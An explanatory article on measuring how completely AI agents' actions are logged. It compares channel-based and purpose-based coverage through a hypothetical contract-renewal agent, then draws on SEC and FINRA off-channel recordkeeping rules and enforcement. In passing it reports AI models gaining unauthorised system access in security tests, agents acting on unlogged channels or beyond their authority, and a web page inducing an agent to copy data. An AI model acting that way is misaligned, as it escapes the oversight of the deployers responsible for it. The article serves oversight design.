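# Defining Monitoring Coverage by Purpose Rather Than Channel for AI Agents

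## What does it mean to define monitoring coverage by purpose?

Monitoring coverage is the share of an AI system's actions that were recorded, out of all those that should have been. It matters most for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in steps by calling tools, running code or sending messages. An agent can place an order or write to a customer while the person who assigned the task is doing something else, and the record may later be the only way to find out what happened.

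An organisation can define monitoring coverage by channel, listing the routes it logs and checking whether everything on those routes was recorded. It can also define coverage by purpose, such as renewing a contract, and check whether everything the agent did for that purpose was recorded, whatever route it used. The same agent doing the same job can score very differently on the two measures.

### How an agent acts

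*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives a typical definition of an AI agent: a large language model "executing in a loop in order to fulfill a goal", with tools that let it interact with its surroundings. In each turn of the loop, the model takes in the task and the results so far and writes a next step, such as a request to open a file. The model produces only text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. A run may take a handful of model calls or thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

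A channel is any route by which an agent acts or communicates. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists tools within a single product that edit files, search code, run commands, fetch web pages, open a browser and start further agents. One use of a channel can involve a single action, such as reading a file, or many. A command can do whatever the operating system allows, and some agents work with little more than a shell, the text interface for giving commands to a computer. An agent with a shell can write a script that contacts a dozen websites and uploads a document, and the harness may record only that one command ran.

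An agent may also give part of its task to a subagent, which is another agent or process that it starts. The subagent may run on the same machine under the same harness, or on another company's service, which may or may not keep its own log. The deployer, the person or organisation that set the first agent to work and gave it access and authority, may not have the records of what the subagent did.

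### Capture and review

The word "monitoring" covers two activities that can fail separately. Capture means that a record of an action exists, and review means that a person or a program examines that record.

The data captured from AI systems varies a good deal. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" for any record produced by using an AI system, including the user's instructions, the model's responses, tool outputs, and details such as timestamps and error codes. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research monitor named TRACE, which is among the more thorough. TRACE stores the complete text that the harness assembles before each model call, every tool call, each change to the agent's memory, and any change to files in the agent's workspace, without exposing the logging software to the agent.

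Many logs also include the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. The trace is especially useful for monitoring because, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, signs of what an agent is trying to do often appear there before they appear in its actions.

Where a monitor attaches to an agent limits what it can capture. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement, in which the monitor hooks into the points where an agent framework, the software kit used to build an agent, makes model calls and tool calls. A separate adapter for each framework translates these events into a shared vocabulary, and the monitor stores each event with its start, its end, whether it succeeded and which earlier event led to it. Developers can extend what the paper calls "monitoring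 coverage" by writing an adapter for each new framework. This suits the engine, which runs agents through standard tests in an environment that the experimenter controls. But in an ordinary company, an agent may have routes to the outside world for which nobody has written an adapter.

A record can also exist but be of little use. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. They class the action as covered but not recoverable. They measure the two properties separately because a system could log every relevant action and still keep too little detail to reconstruct any of them. Records also often lack information about authority. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which surveys 63 public papers, benchmarks and engineering notes on agents, notes that a record of a call to an outside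 service does not show who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result.

Review is usually the scarcer of the two activities. In three incidents, models from the AI company Anthropic gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written after the incidents, acknowledges that the company had watched some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a second-hand account of how the company monitors its internal traffic, lists review rates from all of the traffic in one category to 0.02 per cent in another.

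Still, a record that nobody has examined remains useful for a while. After the incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox, the sealed environment in which such tests run, but it did find various configuration errors that models had used. This search would have been impossible without the transcripts. Users of agents also seem to want records they can check later. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners asked for a record of the agent's activity that they could review afterwards, and 47.7 per cent of respondents to the accompanying survey wanted more transparency about what the agent does. For these reasons, "coverage" will mean capture from here on, and the share of records that someone examines is a separate figure.

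### The same log, two results

Coverage is the number of actions that left a record divided by the number that should have left one. Most of the engineering effort goes into recording actions, but the result depends just as much on who decides which actions should be recorded, and how they decide.

Nian and colleagues define one such fraction, the Action Coverage Rate, as the share of "policy-relevant actions" that are recorded. Their examples of such actions include tool calls, file operations, approvals and handing a task to another agent. They let the deployment context determine which actions count for a particular system, so two deployers could apply the same definition to identical agents and report different numbers.

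A hypothetical case shows how much coverage figures can differ. A company has an agent renew a contract with a laboratory equipment supplier. The company's own systems sit behind a tool gateway, which is software that forwards and logs the agent's tool calls. The agent also has a shell and a web browser, which bypass the gateway. It takes ten actions during the renewal.

| | What the agent does | Channel | In the company's log? |
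|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the current contract | Tool gateway | Yes |
| 2 | Looks up last year's spending with the supplier | Tool gateway | Yes |
| 3 | Requests a quotation | Tool gateway | Yes |
| 4 | Asks a manager to approve the budget | Tool gateway | Yes |
| 5 | Issues the purchase order | Tool gateway | Yes |
| 6 | Files the new contract | Tool gateway | Yes |
| 7 | Collects competitors' prices from the web | Script | No |
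| 8 | Sends the supplier a forecast of next year's orders | Script | No |
| 9 | Obtains a credit report on the supplier | Subagent on another service | No |
| 10 | Accepts a three-year term in return for a discount | Supplier's web chat | No |

Channel-defined coverage counts only actions on the channels the company has listed. If the gateway is the only one listed, six actions should have left a record and all six did, so coverage is 6 of 6, or 100 per cent. Purpose-scoped coverage counts every action that served the purchase. There were ten, so the same log gives coverage of 6 of 10, or 60 per cent. The four missing actions are off-channel, meaning that the agent carried them out on routes the company does not record.

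The 100 per cent figure is accurate and useful as a measure of whether the gateway's logger dropped anything, but it can mislead when circumstances change. If the company adds the shell to its list of monitored channels before it can log it, channel-defined coverage drops to 6 of 8, or 75 per cent, although the agent has done nothing differently and the company has become more candid. Taking the shell off the list again brings the figure back to 100 per cent. If instead, at the next renewal, the agent does the same ten things but handles three of the first six by script, the gateway carries only three actions and logs all three. Channel-defined coverage stays at 100 per cent while purpose-scoped coverage falls from 6 of 10 to 3 of 10. A company that watched only the channel-defined figure would have no warning that work was moving to places it doesn't log.

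Counting by purpose can also reduce the records the company has to keep. If the agent used the gateway to tidy a colleague's calendar between two steps of the renewal, the company would have to keep a record of that action if it counted by channel, but not if it counted by purpose.

Neither fraction accounts for importance. Action 10 commits the company for three years and action 8 gives commercially sensitive figures to the other side of a negotiation, but each counts the same as action 7, a routine look at public prices. An auditor with the gateway log would find a purchase order on three-year terms but no record of how the company came to agree to them. Coverage also depends on what counts as a single action. If the script in action 7 fetched forty web pages and the company counted each page, the total would rise from ten actions to 49 and purpose-scoped coverage would fall to about 12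 per cent. A coverage percentage is therefore of little use until someone has fixed the unit and looked at what is missing.

### The proposal and its difficulties

Under the proposal to define coverage by purpose, the duty to record an action follows from what the action is for, and channels are only a means of meeting that duty.

A covered action is one that must leave a record under the monitoring rule. When coverage is defined by purpose, the action stays covered even if the agent switches from the gateway to a chat window. The deployer must then either find a way to record the chat window or keep the agent out of it, and cannot reduce this duty by leaving the chat window off a list of monitored channels.

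The idea of defining monitoring coverage by purpose comes from financial record-keeping, where firms must keep messages about their business regardless of the medium. It is not an established standard for AI, and the case for applying it to AI agents rests on an analogy between an employee with a private phone and an agent with an unlogged shell. The analogy is imperfect in at least one way, since the employee usually knows which channels are private, while an agent may take the unlogged route only because it was the quickest.

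The example assumed that all ten actions served the purchase and that there were no others. In practice, both are difficult to establish.

In practice, somebody has to judge each action's purpose. The credit report in action 9 might serve the renewal, a general review of suppliers that the same agent is doing that week, or both. The nearest existing proposal groups records by delegation, the grant of authority under which an agent acts. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) propose that software attach a delegation identifier to every action as it happens, and link subagents' delegations to the original one. They argue that this has to be done at the time, because ordinary logs can look the same whichever delegation an action belonged to. For instance, an agent that renews two contracts at once may leave a series of price look-ups that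 don't show which contract each one was for.

A delegation is closer to a purpose than a channel is, because it follows the job across tools and agents. But it records under whose authority an action took place, and Mishra and Sharad state that their system does not infer intent. If a malicious web page induced the purchasing agent to copy the company's customer list, the copying would carry the same identifier as the purchase order. Their system also relies on its own gateway to intercept tool calls, so it would miss the supplier's web chat unless the company routed the browser through that gateway too.

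Actions that left no record are still hard to count. Someone with only the gateway log sees six actions and six entries, and nothing in those entries points to the other four. Nian and colleagues face a similar problem in measuring how many phases of an agent's run a log covers. Their measure alone cannot distinguish a phase that never took place from one that went unrecorded, and they leave this as an open measurement problem. Records kept by someone other than the agent's own monitor sometimes help. The supplier probably has a transcript of the chat, and the credit agency will have sent an invoice. The competitors whose prices the script collected may have a line in a server log, but they have no reason to share it with the company. In practice, then, the denominator of ten would be an estimate, and probably too low.

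## Why do financial record-keeping duties follow content, and how has that worked?

Securities regulators faced a version of this counting problem decades before AI agents existed. A bank cannot count the business messages its staff send from private phones, yet US rules require the bank to keep them. The duty depends on what a message is about, regardless of which system carried it, and the history of these rules is the best available evidence of how such a duty works in practice.

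### The content test

The central provision is Rule 17a-4(b)(4) under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. It requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to preserve "originals of all communications received and copies of all communications sent" that relate to their "business as such". The duty also covers internal memoranda and any approvals of the messages, and it lasts at least three years. The wording does not depend on paper, telephones or computers.

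Email raised the question of whether the rule covered electronic messages at all. The SEC answered it in a short section near the end of *Reporting Requirements for Brokers or Dealers* (1997), a document that chiefly allowed firms to keep their records on electronic media such as optical disks. The SEC observed that broker-dealers used email and the Internet both for important business and for matters unrelated to the firm. It concluded that, for retention purposes, "the content of the electronic communication is determinative", and firms had to keep only those messages that related to their business as such.

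The test therefore covers a business message on a new medium and lets a firm discard a private message, even from a system that records everything. Purpose-scoped coverage worked the same way in the contract renewal example, where it added the supplier's web chat and left out the colleague's calendar.

The SEC gave consistency as its reason. In 1996 it had recommended that industry bodies base their rules for supervising electronic messages on "the content and audience of the message", not merely its electronic form, and it now applied the same standard to retention. The rest of the release also points to a practical reason. The SEC's 1993 proposal had named optical disks as the permitted storage technology. Commenters objected that this excluded equivalents such as optical tape, and the final rule instead set conditions that any electronic medium could meet, such as preventing anyone from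 overwriting or erasing the data. A rule that names a technology needs an amendment whenever the technology changes, and this amendment had taken more than three years.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, later applied the content test to phones. In 2011 it told firms that the duty to keep a message depends on its content, not on the device or technology used to send it. FINRA's *Guidance on Social Networking Websites and Business Communications* (Regulatory Notice 17-18, issued in 2017) applied the same test to texting apps and chat services. FINRA's *Books and Records* now includes emails, instant messages and interactive blogs among its examples.

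Beyond the content test, Notice 17-18 requires a firm that wants to do business through a texting app, or let its staff do so, to "first ensure that it can retain records of those communications". So for each medium, a firm must either record it or keep business off it. FINRA expects firms to train staff to tell business messages from private ones, so in practice the sender often decides which kind a message is.

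None of these documents settles what "business as such" means. They establish that a text message can be a business record, but not which text messages are. Most of the later argument about the rule has been over that question.

### Broad phrase or short list

Other rules are narrower. The SEC's rule for investment advisers, firms that give investment advice for a fee, lists the subjects it covers instead of using a broad phrase. Rule 204-2(a)(7) under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers written communications about recommendations and advice, the movement of funds or securities, the placing or execution of orders, and investment performance.

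The European Union's equivalent is Article 16(7) of the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). It covers communications about trades a firm makes on its own account and about its handling of client orders. Messages intended to lead to a transaction count even if none followed, so a firm cannot wait to see whether a deal closes before deciding what to keep. Unlike the two American rules, the article also addresses devices. A firm must take all reasonable steps to record relevant communications on devices it provides or permits, and to prevent staff from conducting them on private devices it cannot record.

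| | Rule 17a-4(b)(4): US broker-dealers | Rule 204-2(a)(7): US investment advisers | MiFID II Article 16(7): EU investment firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Anything relating to the firm's "business as such" | A list: advice, movement of assets, orders, performance | Own-account trades and client orders, including intended ones |
| Telephone calls | Generally not | No | Yes |
| Minimum retention | Three years | Five years | Five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks |
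| Private devices the firm cannot record | Not in the rule; FINRA tells firms to permit only media they can retain | Not in the rule | Firm must take reasonable steps to prevent their use |

A client's instruction to buy shares falls under all three rules. A manager's text asking a colleague to look after a client during someone's holiday is less clear. It plausibly relates to a broker-dealer's business. But the adviser rule probably does not cover it, because it contains no advice, order, payment or performance figure. The European article probably does not cover it either, because it is not a step towards a trade.

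The table also shows that the American rules have always depended partly on the medium. They cover written communications according to content but exclude speech, so a trader who texts a client must leave a record, while one who says the same sentence by phone need not. The European rule covers fewer subjects but more media. A deployer that defines coverage by purpose would have to decide separately how much of the agent's work the purpose includes and whether to exempt any kind of activity regardless of its purpose.

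The SEC reached numerous settlements with advisers over unrecorded messages, even though the adviser rule lists the records they must keep. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the SEC's reading of the rule in those cases as expansive. Even with a list, someone has to decide whether a particular message relates to a recommendation.

### The enforcement sweep

Before 2021, failing to keep text messages was a minor offence. JonesTrading, a broker-dealer, settled with the SEC for $100,000 in 2020, neither admitting nor denying the SEC's findings. According to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, the case began when the SEC was investigating someone else. Records that the SEC had requested from JonesTrading indicated that the firm's representatives had exchanged texts with the subject of that investigation, and the firm could not produce them. Its policies prohibited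 such texts, but senior managers knew about the practice and had joined in. JD Supra's *Financial Professionals Texting Clients* adds that compliance staff had also texted about the firm's business.

In December 2021 JPMorgan's broker-dealer admitted to widespread record-keeping failures and agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. Seward & Kissel (2022), whose summary of the order doesn't name the bank, report that employees, including supervisors, discussed the firm's securities business by personal text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to at least November 2020. The bank had policies and procedures for retaining business records throughout that period, but it kept none of these messages. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, imposed a separate penalty of $75 million.

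The SEC went on to bring similar charges across the industry until January 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which reproduces an SEC press release, gives the official count as 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties. The SEC's *Addendum to Division of Enforcement Press Release* (2026) gives the same penalty total and attributes $71 million of it to early fiscal year 2025. Some accounts of the sweep give totals of more than $3 billion because they also include the CFTC's penalties.

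The average was about $24 million per action, though the amounts varied widely. Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, put the penalties in the last group of settlements at between $600,000 and $12 million. The twelve firms in that group paid a little over $63 million in total.

Like JPMorgan, most of the firms that settled after it admitted the facts in the SEC's orders and acknowledged breaking the record-keeping rules, but they admitted nothing more. The orders concerned missing records, and the SEC said in its press release that it had identified no direct harm to investors in these cases.

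The SEC issued that press release under new leadership, and in the addendum it calls the sweep "an inappropriate use of enforcement resources" that did little to protect investors. As Choe and Patrone note, the SEC has brought no similar actions since January 2025, although FINRA fined one broker-dealer $750,000 for an off-channel violation in early 2026.

The SEC has nevertheless refused to reopen the old settlements, citing its interest in keeping them final. One of the firms, Apex Clearing, has taken the matter to a federal appeals court. Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Apex Spar Over Off-Channel Communications Sweep Settlement* (2026) reports Apex's argument that the SEC imposed lighter terms on other firms for similar conduct.

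### *SEC v. Arete*

The sweep consisted of settlements, so no judge had to decide what "business as such" meant. A federal court in the Northern District of Illinois took up the question in February 2026, in a case that also involved alleged fraud.

The SEC (2025) alleged that three representatives of the brokerage firm Arete Wealth Management sold clients more than $8 million of shares in Zona Energy, a sham oil and gas company, between about October 2018 and May 2020. Arete had not approved the shares for sale, and the representatives allegedly hid the sales by using personal phones and email, which the firm did not monitor. According to the complaint, Arete's clients and other investors whom the representatives had solicited provided over half the money that Zona raised (SEC, 2025). The SEC charged the firm itself only with failing to keep the messages.

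Arete asked the court to dismiss that charge. It argued that "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague and gave firms no fair notice of what it covered. No court had interpreted the phrase, and in Arete's view the SEC had given no meaningful guidance. Instead, the agency had extended the rule to text messages through settlements, which bound only the parties to them. Arete also cited criticisms of the sweep by the SEC's chairman and two other commissioners.

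The judge rejected all of these arguments. In Choe and Patrone's account, the court found it hard to imagine what "as such" could refer to other than broker-dealer matters. It reproduced one of the text exchanges in its opinion and easily classified the messages, which dealt with "customer solicitations, investments, approvals, and fundraising". Arete had argued that an industry-wide problem pointed to an unclear standard rather than misconduct. The court replied that misconduct does not become excusable because it recurs. It treated the commissioners' criticisms as reasons to modernise the rules, which for now applied as written.

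The judge did not need to decide how far the phrase extends, because a text inviting a customer to invest falls well within a broker-dealer's business on any reading. The opinion gives little guidance on harder cases, such as a message about holiday cover.

The treatment of Zona is more informative. Arete had never approved the shares, so in a sense the sales were not the firm's business. The court looked at the kind of activity, not at whether the firm had authorised it. A purpose-based rule for AI agents would need to be read the same way. If a deployer could exclude everything it had not authorised, it would leave out the actions it most needed to know about.

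The SEC had also charged the representatives with aiding the firm's violation, which required some evidence of what they knew. The court inferred that they knew the firm would not retain the messages, because they were aware of Arete's policy against texting and the complaint alleged that they texted to avoid the firm's review. Choe and Patrone point out that the ruling leaves open how much more the SEC would have to prove, and whether any decision to move a conversation off-channel might be enough. The same inference would be hard to draw about an agent that used an unlogged shell because it was quicker and had no policy against doing so in its instructions.

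The judge made these rulings on a motion to dismiss, when a court assumes that the complaint's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the SEC has yet to prove its case. Other courts do not have to follow a district judge's reading. Perera (2026) reported in *Arete Wealth, GC Can't Slip SEC Claims In Offering Fraud Suit* that the judge also dismissed some claims concerning off-channel messages, including a theory that two of the representatives committed securities fraud by using such messages to hide their conduct.

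### The case against the rule

The best-known criticism of the sweep came from two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, who dissented from a September 2024 action against the investment bank Qatalyst Partners. They considered the bank's efforts to comply well-intentioned and noted that it had been working to address off-channel messages for at least sixteen years. If such a firm was still in breach, they argued, "it does not appear that firms have an achievable path to compliance". The SEC imposed no penalty on Qatalyst, which had reported itself, but the bank still has a violation on its record.

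SIFMA, the main trade association for US broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, makes the industry's case at more length in its letter to the SEC, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025). SIFMA argues that the original rules covered formal written communications and deliberately left out speech. Because people now text what they would once have said in a brief phone call, the rules have come to cover much of what used to be conversation. SIFMA also argues that firms have had no adequate guidance on the limits of what they must keep, and that the extra records cost a lot without protecting investors.

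SIFMA also objects that the SEC's enforcement staff applied strict liability, holding a firm at fault whenever a business message was missing, however hard the firm had tried to prevent this. Clients often choose the medium, and a firm that refuses to text them may lose business to competitors that have no record-keeping duty. Most of the cases revealed no violation beyond the missing records.

The association would replace "business as such" with a duty to keep client-facing messages that substantively concern investment advice or transactions. The duty would not cover emojis, unsolicited incoming messages or notes such as "I am running late." It would also exclude text in shared documents and data rooms, and staff's exchanges with AI tools. A firm with reasonable policies and procedures would have a safe harbor protecting it from liability if some messages still went missing.

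Gibson Dunn, another law firm, notes that SIFMA presents its proposals as a return to the rules' original purpose, which SIFMA takes to be preserving formal messages to clients. This part of its case is hard to reconcile with Rule 17a-4(b)(4), which expressly includes internal memoranda, and with the SEC's 1997 release, which covered inter-office email. FINRA had also spelled out in 2017 that the rule applied to texting, and the JonesTrading case followed in 2020. When the sweep began in December 2021, the main change was the size of the penalties.

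The comparison with phone calls is harder to answer. American regulators accepted for decades that they would have no record of most conversations, and texting put many of those conversations in writing without making them more important. A rule that follows content should have a reason to treat texts and calls differently, and the main reason is convenience, since a text already exists in a form that a firm can keep.

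Neither side has much evidence about harm. Investigators usually cannot tell what missing messages said, so the absence of proven harm is weak evidence that there was none. JonesTrading's texts mattered to the SEC because they bore on a separate investigation. But after 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties, one might expect the SEC to identify some investors whom better records would have protected, and it now states that no direct harm was identified in those cases.

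The main argument for keeping a content test is that people can avoid a rule tied to particular media by switching to others. If Arete's duty had covered only its own email system, the representatives could have avoided it by using a different phone, which they allegedly did. This objection doesn't apply to most of SIFMA's proposal, because it would narrow the duty by subject and recipient. The texts to clients about Zona would still be covered, but messages among the representatives, or between them and Zona's promoters, might not be.

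The exemption for shared documents is easier to exploit. It depends on where someone writes, so a salesperson who wanted to recommend a stock without leaving a record could type the recommendation into a document the client had open. People would then use the exempt channel for the messages they least wanted kept.

A safe harbor avoids this problem because it changes what happens to a firm that fails to keep some covered messages, without changing which messages are covered. It would suit a duty that nobody can meet in full, provided that "reasonable policies" means more than a written ban like the one JonesTrading had.

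### Proposed changes

The SEC has accepted that the rules need work. Its regulatory agenda, published on July 7, 2026, lists a proposal to clarify "business as such" for broker-dealers and another to amend the adviser rule, both targeted for October 2026. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the broker-dealer proposal might remove the phrase, and that the compliance consultant Amy Lynch attributes the changes to lessons from the sweep. The adviser proposal aims to address the "appropriate scope" of the rule and the burdens it creates for electronic communications, according to K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026).

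It is unclear whether the SEC issued either proposal in October. No report of one had come to light by early December 2026, which is consistent with a delay but does not prove one. The agenda's dates are not binding, and K&L Gates expected proposals from late 2026 through 2027. At least one other proposal with an October target came late. Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reported it in November.

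The likely direction is easier to predict than the timing. Peirce left the SEC on October 2, and Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) notes that this leaves only two commissioners, Chairman Paul Atkins and Uyeda. Both have criticised the sweep. They may well narrow the subject matter of the duty, but as the law firms describe them, neither project would go back to defining it by medium. The existing rules remain in force until the SEC amends them, and K&L Gates warns that the agency's examiners will expect firms to comply.

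### Responsibility without records

The content test has worked well for deciding who is responsible for a missing message. JPMorgan could not defend itself by arguing that WhatsApp was not one of its systems, and Arete's policy against texting did not get the charge against the firm dismissed. A rule limited to company systems would have given both firms a defense and rewarded them for providing as few systems as possible.

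The rule was much less effective at producing the messages. The principle had applied to email since 1997, and FINRA had extended it to texting apps by 2017, yet JPMorgan's staff were still conducting business on unrecorded phones in late 2020, and the SEC found similar failures at dozens of other firms. The rule also didn't make the gaps easy to find. The SEC learned of JonesTrading's missing texts because it requested records from the firm while investigating someone else, and those records pointed to the texts.

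The weak point was FINRA's condition that a firm must be able to retain messages on a medium before it permits business there. Many firms met this condition formally by banning texting. A ban was easy to write, but the firms had taken responsibility for a channel they had almost no control over. Employees still had their phones, clients kept texting, and the supervisors who were supposed to enforce the ban were breaking it themselves.

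A deployer often has more control over an agent's channels than an employer has over its traders' phones, which it does not own. A company that runs an agent on its own machines decides which programs, network connections and passwords the agent has. It can therefore apply FINRA's condition in software by withholding a channel until it can record what happens there. This control weakens when the agent can run arbitrary code or hand work to a subagent on someone else's service, where the company may have no more control than a bank has over a private phone.

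## What must firms record about AI agents today?

No US rule specifies what broker-dealers must record about AI agents. Their existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system does the work, according to a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers cited in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). But regulators wrote those duties with letters, emails and trades in mind, and much of what an agent does is none of these. The European Union has passed logging duties specifically for AI systems, but the main ones do not apply yet.

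### Is a prompt a record?

A prompt is the text a person or program gives a model, and the output is what the model returns. Rule 17a-4(b)(4) applies only to communications, so the first question is whether an exchange with a model counts as a communication.

*AI Prompts and Responses* (Diamond and Sheridan, June 2026) uses a hypothetical case to set out both sides. A compliance officer uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft the firm's procedure for reviewing its staff's securities trades. The firm adopts the draft, which lacks some key elements. When FINRA asks who wrote it, the officer admits to using ChatGPT and has not kept the prompts or responses. FINRA accuses the firm of failing to keep records and supervise the officer.

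The firm could argue that communication takes place between people, and that the officer was giving a command to software, much like a search query or a spreadsheet formula. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) notes that internet searches have not historically counted as records. The firm could also argue that a compliance procedure is not part of its "business as such", which is trading securities. That argument became weaker when the court in *SEC v. Arete* rejected a firm's attempt to exclude texts about compliance matters.

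The argument for keeping the exchange is that it served the same purpose as an internal memorandum. An examiner could use it to see what the officer asked for and how much thought went into the procedure. If such exchanges don't count as records, staff could use a chat window to take shortcuts that examiners would not see.

Diamond and Sheridan also give a more literal argument for retention. A prompt to a public chatbot goes to a company whose employees may read it, so it is indirectly a communication with them. This argument is hard to accept, because a web search also goes to a company with employees. It would also make the duty depend on where the model runs, since a firm that ran the same model on its own computers would have nothing to keep. The SEC rejected that sort of dependence on the medium in 1997.

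The comparison with a memorandum is better but also limited. Many things, including phone calls, would be useful to an investigator, but the American rule leaves most of them out.

Agents make both comparisons harder to apply. No person writes or reads most of the prompts in an agent's run, and these prompts look more like a spreadsheet's calculations than memoranda. But the agent may also email a client in the same run, and that email is a communication from the firm on almost any reading. It may also brief a subagent on the client's portfolio, which would be an internal memorandum if the recipient were a colleague. A single answer for all prompts and outputs therefore makes little sense, and someone would have to sort them by what each one does.

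Many of an agent's actions are not communications. Rule 17a-3, which lists the records a broker must create, requires a memorandum of each customer order, so a firm must record any such order its agent places. Neither rule plainly requires a record of the files the agent opened first or the trades it considered and rejected.

### How firms are coping

By the autumn of 2026, regulators had not settled what firms must record about AI agents. Diamond and Sheridan expected them to say nothing more definite than that the rules are technologically neutral. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) still answered "it depends" that September in *AI compliance*, a law firm's podcast. An output that is evidence of a firm's compliance process may be a record, while a draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be.

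The law is clearer for chatbots that deal with the public. FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system produced them. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025) explains that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on its audience, and that each category has its own retention duties.

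Lawyers give two different accounts of how firms treat internal use of AI, and neither includes figures. Diana and colleagues think that most firms accept the risk of not capturing everything, because their legal and compliance departments do not want to obstruct the use of AI. To reduce that risk, some firms keep staff's exchanges with Microsoft's Copilot assistant for longer than usual, but do not move them into the tamper-proof archive that holds official records. Saurack sees firms moving towards treating AI interactions as records, and suggests doing so by default when customer information is involved. Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC's current leadership is unlikely to seek a large fine over missing prompts.

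Much of the advice is to use approved tools that keep a log. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), for example, suggests that firms train staff and provide such tools to reduce "off-channel GenAI usage". This resembles FINRA's older condition for texting apps and has the same weakness. A firm can log everything on its approved platform and still have no record of what the compliance officer typed into a personal account.

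SIFMA's letter asks the SEC to exclude "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools" from the recordkeeping rule, on the ground that they are not communications between natural persons. That is defensible for the officer's chat with ChatGPT, but it could remove much of the rule for agents. Read literally, the exclusion would cover an email in which an agent recommends a share to a client. A human broker who typed the same email would have to keep it, so a firm could reduce its recordkeeping duty by handing more of its correspondence to agents. SIFMA may not intend this, and its letter would leave firms' duty to supervise communications unchanged, but it is difficult to supervise messages that nobody has kept.

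### FINRA's guidance on agents

FINRA has given firms some advice on AI agents, which it first discussed in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. The report's section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, begins by stating that FINRA's rules and the securities laws apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, including the rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system suited to its business.

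Most of the remaining text describes practices that firms "may" consider. These practices include storing logs of prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting", recording which model version was used and when, and having people check the outputs. For agents, FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor access to systems and data, where to put human oversight, how to restrict what an agent can do, and how to "track agent actions and decisions".

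Tracking agents' actions would cover more than Rule 17a-4(b)(4), which is limited to communications. It would also help with two risks FINRA lists: agents may go beyond their user's "actual or intended scope and authority", and multi-step reasoning tasks may be difficult to trace or explain afterwards. But to spot an overstep in a log, a firm would also need a statement of what it had authorised the agent to do.

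*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's January 2026 post on FINRA's website, repeats these risks and describes six types of agent that firms were beginning to explore. The post adds no advice on logging and, according to its disclaimer, creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. But its list of agent types shows that a rule about communications and orders would apply unevenly. An agent that executes trades produces orders, and one that talks to clients produces messages. An agent that rewrites the firm's order-routing code may produce neither, although a mistake in that code could affect every client.

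Saurack cites a KPMG survey from June 2026 in which 51 per cent of banks were piloting AI agents, and reports that the bank BNY has 134 "digital employees", each with its own login credentials and a human manager. With separate logins, an access log can distinguish the agent's actions from its manager's.

FINRA's suggestions are optional but carry some weight. Troutman's *Key Takeaways from FINRA’s 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes FINRA's report as creating no new legal obligations but "clearly designed as an exam and enforcement roadmap". A firm could decline to log its agent's actions without breaking any rule about logs, but it might then struggle to convince an examiner that its supervision of the agent was reasonably designed, as Rule 3110 requires.

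The next edition came out on December 7, 2026, and its advice on agents is more concrete. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA now suggests detailed activity logs, narrow system access and clear authority to shut an agent down. FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of systems that trade, make payments or modify accounts, though Ruppert's list includes agents that execute trades. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The logs remain a suggested practice, and Almazora reports no decision on whether prompts are records.

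### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main logging duties to "high-risk" AI systems. Most of these systems are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts. The Act divides the duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it.

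Article 12 concerns how the provider builds the system. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system", with a level of traceability appropriate to its intended purpose. The log must capture events relevant to three ends:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
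- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

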